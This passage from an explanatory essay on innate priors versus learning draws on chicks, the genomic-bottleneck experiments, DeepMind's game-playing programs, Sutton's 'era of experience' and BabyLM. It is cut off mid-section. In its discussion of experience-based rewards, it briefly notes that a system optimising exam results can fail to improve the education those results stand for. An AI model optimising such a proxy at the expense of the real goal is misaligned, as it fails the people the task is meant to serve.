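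Innate structure can also help an animal learn. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places. Zador treats the tendency to form such maps as innate and each map as learned.

Byrnes replies that Zador never considers that the cortex may be very different from the brainstem. This reply works well for the colt, since walking may not need the cortex. It is less convincing for the rat's map, because the hippocampus belongs to the part of the brain that is supposed to learn from scratch. Byrnes could say that the cells are useless until the rat has filled in a map, but then he and Zador would mostly be disagreeing about words.

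### Squeezing a network through a genome

The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. Zador calls the limit on its size the genomic bottleneck, and suspects that it is useful because it forces evolution to keep general rules for wiring the brain and drop details that work only in special cases.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea with two neural networks. A large one performs the task, like a brain. A small one generates the weights of the large one, like a genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, which stand for molecules on the surface of a cell. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The procedure goes like this:

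1. Train the large network on its task for a few steps.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations.
4. Repeat until the large network does well immediately after step 3.

The researchers used images of handwritten digits and colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. The network had to choose among ten categories for each image, so random guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy.

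| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to chance, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. In two video games, networks compressed by up to about 3,500-fold still played nearly perfectly from the first episode.

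This is clear evidence that a short code can contain a lot of innate skill. The small network for the digits has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. The human genome could hold almost 100,000 codes of that size.

The effect on learning was less impressive. With the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then improved no faster than a network that had started with random weights and reached the same score. A network with innate skill at digits learned to recognize types of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights.

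Other tests went better. The code from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way to run as fast as possible often tumbled or slid on its back, whereas the compressed networks produced a conventional run. They also adapted faster than copies of the uncompressed networks when gravity was 50 per cent stronger. A code too short to store odd tricks seems more likely to produce solutions that work elsewhere. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), fits this. Directly learned weights became more complicated for the most recently learned tasks, but the generated weights stayed simple.

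The experiments achieve far less compression than a human genome does. An article in SciTechDaily puts the compression that the brain implies at 400,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could encode very large networks, because the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. They acknowledge that step 2 is biologically unrealistic, since it writes what an individual has learned straight into its genome. Real evolution cannot do this and works more slowly. Both evolution and the method reach a short code through a long search, and the network that starts with 94 per cent does so because of all the training in earlier rounds.

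### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Nativists assume that a newborn's experience is too poor to learn from. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University test this by controlling everything a newborn chick sees and giving neural networks the same views. Chicks suit this research because they can walk on their first day and grow up without a parent.

In Wood's original experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For a week, each chick watched its object turn back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object and like to stay near it. In the second week, the chick's own object appeared on one wall and a strange one on the opposite wall. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with its own object. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint,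 even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the strange object did.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what an agent would see as it moved around. Networks that started with random weights learned from these recordings, using 10,000 images from each version of the chamber. They developed the same recognition skill as the chicks. Those that used time as a teaching signal also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

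*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had already tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about the structure of images than the convolutional networks common in computer vision. Training made each network's internal codes more alike for frames up to 300 milliseconds apart and less alike for other pairs. Each network trained on 80,000 images, just over two hours of video, but went through them 100 times. All the transformers matched or beat the chicks, though the smallest did less well than the others. Convolutional networks did slightly better than the transformers.

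To test a network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on top with labelled images of both objects. In the main test, the classifier was trained on 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested on a twelfth. In a harder version, it was trained on only one range, and the networks still performed about as well as the chicks. But the chicks had no labels and had never seen the strange object before the tests, so the comparison is looser than "the same experience" suggests. Without any labels, the networks did better than chance.

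Even so, the results seriously weaken the argument that newborns' experience is too poor to explain their abilities. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn gets about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming its visual system learns from ten a second and it sleeps half the time. A world with one object in it contains enough information to learn to recognise that object from new angles.

The results do not show that chicks learn to see in this way. A network can learn something that a chick has from birth, just as a person can learn to build a web, which a spider does by instinct. In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, an essay for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Wood describes his networks as blank slates with no innate knowledge. They have no stored facts about objects, but their training builds in the assumption that whatever is in view now is probably the same thing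 that was there a third of a second ago, which is a useful prior in a world of lasting objects. The chick also had an innate urge to stay near its object, which Byrnes would assign to the steering part. The network needed a classifier instead.

Shared failures are better evidence of a shared way of learning, because a chick with a complete innate system for objects should not need particular experiences. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* gives neural networks the same test and, as its title indicates, argues that transformers and newborn brains share limits.

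Other work from this line of research favours Spelke. Object permanence is the expectation that a thing continues to exist while it is out of sight. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested 16 chicks in chambers without solid objects. Even their food was grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does. The chicks kept the expectation even when their experience contradicted it. Sixteen chicks is a small sample, but a learner that only fits what it sees should have given up the expectation, so this looks like a strong prior that the chicks had before they saw anything.

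Recognising an object from new angles is only one part of seeing. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, chicks that had seen one object against one background had to recognise it against others, and artificial chicks took the same test. The paper still describes machine-learning algorithms as needing more data than brains do, so the success with viewpoints should not count as a general match between machines and brains.

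### What a childhood says about speed

People take about twenty years to grow up, and Zador notes that they may spend more time learning than any other animal. Someone awake fifteen hours a day is awake for about 350 million seconds by age eighteen. At ten images a second, that is 3.5 billion images. A child therefore gets a lot of visual experience, even though it hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

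Part of this time has little to do with learning, because a child's body and brain have to grow, and a machine could skip that part. A machine could not hurry other parts, because a dropped cup takes time to fall and a teacher answers at the speed of speech. A machine would also need a body, or a very good simulator. The chicks in Wood's chambers got their varied views by walking around and moving their heads. In a talk given by his colleague Samantha Wood, Wood (2026) attributes such abilities to general networks in bodies that suit their tasks.

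An AI that starts nearly blank would also need a substitute for what evolution supplies. Zador argues that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and childhood, so it is unfair to expect a network with random weights to learn from as little data as a child does. Engineers may not have to repeat all of that work. Byrnes thinks they could copy much of the brain's layout from the neuroscience literature. Zador also sees reason for optimism because human intelligence may be only a small step from a mouse's. Modern humans evolved a few hundred thousand years ago, very recently in evolutionary terms, and he sees no evidence that their brains use any fundamentally new principle. But in 2019 he thought the gap between AI and a mouse might be much larger than that between a mouse and a human.

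Without teachers, people would need longer than twenty years to learn what they know as adults. Humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years, and for almost all of that time nobody could read, let alone do calculus. A student can now learn calculus in a year or two because other people spent centuries working it out. So a childhood is good evidence of how fast a capable learner can absorb what others already know. A machine without the human record would also have to make the discoveries itself, which took many people thousands of years. Many copies of a machine could share the work and pass on their results faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

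## Experiments with machines that learn games and simulated worlds without human examples

In 2017 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It started with random weights and played against itself. Within three days it had rediscovered much of what people have learned about Go over thousands of years and found some strategies that were new to them.

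In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A beginner can learn the rules in minutes, but no scientist ever found good rules of thumb for a Go program, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from people instead. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that it trained on 160,000 games by human experts before it played against itself. In March 2016 one version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without copying human games.

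### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. With random weights, both are nonsense. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, improve them with a loop:

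1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
2. A tree search tests the proposal. It follows 1,600 possible lines of play, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that have turned out well so far. The network estimates the result at the end of each line, and the search averages the estimates for each move.
3. The program plays a move that the search tried often. It then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
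4. The rules determine who won.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates move closer to the actual result.

The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

Suppose a position has only two sensible moves. The network gives A a probability of 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, but the search finds a good reply to A and spends 1,120 of its 1,600 lines on B. The targets for the network are now 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. If the network also estimated the result at 0.2 and the player went on to lose, that estimate should have been −1. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the training procedure reduces this error:

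(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the estimate, π is the search's preference for each move, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. In this example, the first part is 1.44 and the second is 1.64. The second part would fall to 1.19 if the network raised its probability for B to 20 per cent.

A program can learn from its own random games because the rules provide new information. Near the end of a game, some lines of search reach a finished position, where the rules determine who won. The network learns to recognise positions that lead to these outcomes, so later searches can stop earlier and still get a useful estimate. Repeating this process teaches the network to judge earlier and earlier positions, back to the openings.

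The program still needed search to play at full strength. The final version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, slightly less than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

### Speed and experience

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had first learned from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

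*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that Lee Sedol has probably played around 50,000 games in his life. The three-day run used about a hundred times as many, and the 40-day run nearly six hundred times as many. The machine was much less sample-efficient than Lee, but it finished quickly because it played many games at once. A move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 200 moves took about 80 seconds. Playing 4.9 million such games one after another would have taken more than twelve years.

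The comparison with Lee is a little unfair to the machine, though, because Lee had teachers and books and did not have to work out the theory of Go alone. Silver and colleagues describe that theory as the product of millions of games over thousands of years. Compared with that history, a few million games seems a reasonable amount of experience for a learner starting from nothing. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether this result made a sudden leap to superhuman AI more likely.

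DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within a day. This is good evidence that copying people can hold a learner back, at least where the learner has another way to find out what works. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

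### Removing more of the human contribution

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. Rotating or mirroring a Go board gives an equivalent position, so the programmers used eight versions of each one. They also tuned the search settings for Go. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used neither the eight versions nor the Go-specific settings. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same network design and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They trained a separate copy for each game and then played 100-game matches against strong programs.

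| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that experts had refined by hand. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's learning made up for searching far fewer positions.

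AlphaZero's training times were short partly because it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the networks. One such chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone. People still supplied the complete rules and a way of writing down each position that included details such as whether a player could still castle. The exact format for the moves seems to have mattered little. When the researchers replaced their structured list of chess and shogi moves with a flat one, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

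AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the board after each imagined move. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned to predict the consequences of moves instead. It turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each move. It is trained only to make good predictions about moves, results and rewards, not to reproduce the board, so it can develop its own internal rules if those work better for planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the three board games and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games, where it was given the screen images but no rules to use in its search. People still provided the games, the scores, and a list of legal moves in the real position, though not in the imagined ones.

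Minecraft poses a different problem because rewards can be very far apart. In its large world of blocks, a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools, mine stone, find and smelt iron, and make a better pickaxe. A learner making random moves will almost never do all of this. Earlier systems had relied on recordings of people playing, which DreamerV3 did not need. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch. Like MuZero, it learns to predict the results of its actions, and it then practises on situations it predicts. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks.

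"From scratch" again has a limited meaning here. The researchers rewarded the agent the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, and they made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game. The rewards amount to a list of the right steps, which is a good deal of help even though nobody demonstrated any moves.

The next version, Dreamer 4, went back to human examples. It learned its model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to include it. It first imitated the players and then improved by practising inside that model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds without interacting with the game during training, and that it used a hundredth of the data of an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned offline.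 Practising this way would be very useful for a robot, which can break itself or something else while it learns. But the researchers avoided trial and error in the actual environment by turning to a record of what people do, which fits the objection to Byrnes that engineers can combine almost any new method with imitation.

All of these systems used learning rules that people had designed. DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2025, learned its own. A learning rule normally determines how an agent changes its predictions after it sees a reward. In DiscoRL, a second neural network sets the targets for those predictions. Many agents learn from these targets in many games, and an outer procedure adjusts the second network so that the agents score higher. The resulting rule outperformed every existing rule on the standard set of Atari games.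 It also outperformed several leading algorithms on types of games not used to discover it.

This is direct evidence that people need not write the learning rule. They still wrote the outer procedure that searches for the rule, and chose the games, the scores and the general form of the agent. The process resembles evolution, which also produced a way of learning through many animals living and learning. In both cases, finding the way of learning takes much more experience than any one learner needs to use it.

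### Whether search counts as innate knowledge

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The scientific paper said the program started *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this was badly wrong. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes a mind's abilities as a function of four things:

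cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

The letters stand for innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. AlphaGo Zero had all three. Its programmers built in the tree search, which training could not have produced. They also built in convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere on the board, so a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. They supplied the rules and the layout of the board from the start too.

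Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. That program had no rules, no search and no special treatment of symmetry, so it was closer to a blank slate. He suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to the extra structure. He offers no experiment for the suspicion, but DeepMind's measurements support the inference. With the same training games, engineers gained over 600 Elo points by replacing the older network design with a newer one, and about another 600 by having one network both choose moves and estimate who would win. A lead of 600 points means winning roughly 97 per cent of games.

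The usual reply is that search and convolution are general methods and contain no knowledge of Go. Looking ahead helps in almost any turn-based game, and the search procedure includes no information about which arrangements of stones are strong. AlphaZero supports this reply because it learned three rather different games with one design. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

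Marcus had also predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero tested this within two years. It kept the search and added machinery for learning a model, but no longer had the rules built in. In Marcus's notation, *a* grew a little and *k* shrank. This looks like a partial success for Marcus and a larger one for DeepMind, since MuZero gained a way of learning and needed less innate knowledge.

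Marcus's argument is decisive against a blank slate but much weaker against a near-blank start. A competent programmer can write a tree search in a few pages of code, while the trained network contains more about Go than anyone has written down. Marcus would answer that the built-in code is the important part, and that other subjects will need different built-in code. Language might need built-in operations on sentence structure, and dealing with people might need an innate grasp of what others intend. He lists ten candidates for innate knowledge and abilities, including objects, causality and a sense of costs and benefits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told him in a debate that none of them had to be innate.

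Marcus's point about scope is harder to answer. Success at Go, chess and shogi suggests that the method will work for other games with two players, no hidden information, no chance and a clear winner. It is weaker evidence that the method will work for tasks less like these games. Marcus complains that the conclusions of the AlphaGo Zero paper omit this caution, although the paper does say in its methods section that the approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information.

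He also points out how narrow the resulting skill is. Someone who plays Go well can play on a smaller board, try to lose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero would probably need new training for the first two and has no way to do the third. It plays far better than any human but has very little of the general intelligence needed to pick up a related task.

### Many tasks in one world

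DeepMind tried to produce that flexibility by training one agent on a huge variety of tasks. Its simulated world, XLand, contains ramps, walls and simple objects, and its games include versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent receives a first-person view of the world and a description of its goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the team trained agents on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, while an automatic procedure kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

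The team then tested the agents on games it had held back. The agents scored some reward in every game that a person could solve, though an agent can do that without playing well. More impressively, about half an hour of extra training let an agent improve on some hard new tasks that an agent starting from random weights could not learn at all.

A later system, AdA (for "adaptive agent"), did not need the extra training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent has to find out which ones do. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Its weights no longer change at this stage, so it adapts only through its memory. On new tasks of this kind, AdA improved within minutes, about as fast as the human players in the study.

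So reinforcement learning can produce a fast learner as well as a skilled player. Slow training shapes a network that tries actions and changes its plan based on the results. This ability is closer to general intelligence than anything AlphaZero did, and it answers part of Marcus's complaint about flexibility.

The tasks are less varied than they sound, however. The team counts some 10^40 possible tasks, but all of them have the same physics, controls and kinds of objects. Human players adapted to XLand using a lifetime of experience from outside it, while AdA had practised in this one world for billions of steps. Nothing in the experiment suggests that AdA could adapt to a setting outside XLand, such as a kitchen. AdA also loses what it has learned about a task when the task ends and its memory clears, so it has to discover the same rule again the next time.

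### The bitter lesson and the big world

Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, would regard most of Marcus's list as a mistake. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning, two general methods that can make use of more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because the successful methods owed so little to the researchers' understanding.

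DeepMind's series of game-playing programs is probably the best illustration of this lesson, since each program had less built in than the one before and played at least as well. But in all of Sutton's examples, more computing power made it possible to use far more experience, which either the machine could generate or people had already recorded. The essay gives less guidance about subjects in which experience is scarce and a faster computer can't produce more. In those subjects, a well-chosen prior may be the only way to learn in a reasonable time.

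Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since added the big world hypothesis, according to which the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that an agent can only approximate the world and has to keep updating its approximation. Similarly, a delivery driver who can remember the map of only one town does better if he learns the streets of the town he is in and forgets the last one than if he keeps a fixed map, even if no street ever changes.

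This argument fits poorly with the evidence from games. A computer can hold the complete rules of Go and simulate them without error, so the game's world is small. If the hypothesis is right, AlphaGo Zero learned under conditions that no agent outside a game will ever have. Sutton and Javed draw that conclusion about artificial experience and call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that interviewed them.

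### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton nevertheless both predict, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the data that people have produced. Such agents would learn over months or years and use internal simulations to predict the consequences of their actions, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises. Their rewards would come from measurements in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

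The forecast may be right, but the rewards are its weak part. Winning is the whole aim of Go, whereas a good exam result is only a sign of an education, and a system that optimises exam results can fail to improve the rest of that education. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct the choice of measurements through feedback. This would help with problems people notice soon enough, and it would bring human judgment back into the training.

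Silver registered his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London in November 2025. It aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Early reports said it was raising about $1 billion at a valuation of roughly $4 billion before the new money, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was valued at $5 billion and had six more cofounders, listed in Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. They include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand.

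The company has people who know these methods as well as anyone, but it has announced only money, staff and computers. The scientific case for its approach still rests on its founders' work at DeepMind, nearly all of it in games and simulators. Investors evidently find that case persuasive, but the company's high valuation reflects their hopes and doesn't add to the experimental evidence.

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says the field needs fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the agent is meant to run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses and far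 less than one of today's AI chips.

Oak Lab can at least cite a published result on continual learning. In 2024 Sutton and other researchers reported in *Nature* that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They gave a network thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth task, about the same as a simple network without hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units to random values, and networks that used it kept learning.

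Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the same ideas. The published result does not establish this, because a network can stay good at learning new things while it forgets old ones, as the delivery driver does.

### From closed worlds to an open one

An advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the games are never hopeless or too easy. XLand, by contrast, needed a special procedure to choose suitable tasks, and the Minecraft researchers supplied intermediate rewards. Training a machine to discover new medicines from a near-blank start would need a similar series of steps from random behaviour to useful drugs. Nobody knows how to write one, and the tasks don't naturally come in order of difficulty.

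A learned simulator could reduce the number of real trials, but its mistakes accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, a plan of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of going as predicted. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its simulated games followed the actual rules. MuZero and the Dreamer systems show that a learned model can be good enough in a game, where the learner can check its model against the real game as often as needed. Checking is much harder in a hospital, where some mistakes are permanent.

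The experiments are still strong evidence on the first of the three questions, whether such learning is possible. It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as it was before 2017, that a machine can reach expert knowledge of a deep subject without learning from experts, provided that trials are easy to run and success is unambiguous. The experiments also show that, under those conditions and with thousands of chips, days can be enough. They don't show how long learning would take when either condition fails.

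Mathematics and programming are easier to learn this way than medicine because a computer can often check an answer easily, and the result is almost as clear as a win or loss in Go. Developers have used such checks to train language models to reason by trial and error, although those models first learn from a large amount of human text.

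## Experiments with child-sized data and with reasoning learned without human examples

A child learns to talk, argue and do arithmetic in a few years, but a language model that can do these things has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some researchers have tested how much of that text a model needs by training models on only as much language as a child hears. Others have a model practise reasoning without human examples, though they usually start with one already trained on a large part of the internet.

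### The data gap

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five. At that rate of 10 million a year, a twelve-year-old has heard about 120 million.

Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A token of English is about three-quarters of a word, so that is roughly 11 trillion words, or more than 90,000 times what the twelve-year-old has heard. A child would have to listen for over a million years to hear that many. Alibaba's Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, which puts the ratio above 200,000. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower ratio of 1,000 to 10,000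 for large language models in general.

These ratios count only words. By age twelve, a child has been awake for about 240 million seconds. The eyes send the brain roughly a megabyte a second, or about 240 terabytes over that time, while DeepSeek-V3's training text would take up about 60 terabytes. LeCun often uses a similar calculation to argue that children get more data than language models. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

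Children can also learn by acting. A child who wonders whether a stone floats can drop it in the bath, while a model in pretraining can learn the answer only if someone has written about it. Every child also starts with whatever evolution stored in the genome's 775 megabytes. That is tiny compared with 60 terabytes of text, but its size is a poor measure of its value, because each useful bit of prior information can halve the number of possibilities a learner has to search.

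### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits models to roughly the number of words a child encounters. Under the current rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers offer a collection of speech to children, stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may use other text. Entrants can usually train a model on the same text ten times. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains, a thousand-word article read ten times still counts as one article but gives the model ten thousand words of exposure. This is generous, because children hear a conversation only once, even if they remember some of it.

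The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent, and their pooled judgments score 96 per cent. In the challenge's first year, the best entries beat leading language models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and language understanding. A machine evidently doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of basic English grammar.

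Models do worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner that moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Most questions a child hears fit both rules, yet children settle on the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children have innate constraints specific to language. Models trained on conversations with children tend towards the wrong rule, which follows word order and ignores sentence structure. GPT-2, an older design from OpenAI, hardly beat chance on such questions whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

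Bazin and colleagues conclude that the challenge has neither refuted Chomsky nor proved him right. The second conclusion is fair, because the failure of today's networks is weak evidence about other general learners. Wilcox (2025) and other organisers of the challenge are more positive. They think it showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child might. The scores fit both readings, since the models do well on common grammar and badly on the rare constructions that Chomsky's argument depends on.

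Making the training more childlike has helped surprisingly little. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Arranging the text from simple to complex didn't consistently improve results. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baseline models, and no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the ordinary ones. This may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to use pictures or feedback at this scale.

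The small models have a more serious shortfall in their ability to learn. Large language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing the small models this way but concluded that they had too little data for the ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work which found that the mechanism behind it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as much language as sixteen to thirty children combined hear by the age of twelve. With current methods, then, a model trained on as much language as a child hears learns most of the grammar but doesn't develop the ability to learn quickly that makes a child intelligent.

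### Words from a head camera

Children learn their first words by connecting sounds with things they can see. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to do the same with recordings from a small head camera. A boy called Sam wore the camera now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which produced 61 hours of usable recordings. They include more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances by people near him, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. If he was awake for eleven hours a day, the recordings cover about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

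The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. The data had no labels showing which word in "look at the ball" referred to the round thing in the picture, so the network had to learn this from "ball" coming up more often when a ball was in view.

To test it, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from Sam's surroundings, one of which matched the word. It chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time for 22 common words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet did only a few points better. Its own accuracy was about 35 per cent with pictures of isolated objects that Sam had never seen. Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that the network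 had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes.

The result is good evidence that a general learning method can connect some nouns with objects, even with a small part of one child's experience. But people had transcribed the speech, so the network did not have to work out where one word ends and the next begins, which takes infants months. The network also learned to match names with things, which involves hardly any reasoning, although a child needs to do it before reasoning about those things.

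### Learning rules by watching

A child who has seen many things fall expects the next one to fall too, and may develop some idea of why. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) take up Turing's child machine and try to build a network, called NEO, that forms such explanations without language. NEO receives pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after it, but no information about what caused the change or which pairs have the same cause.

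In the simplest version, an object moves around a grid of 10 × 10 squares. NEO learns like this:

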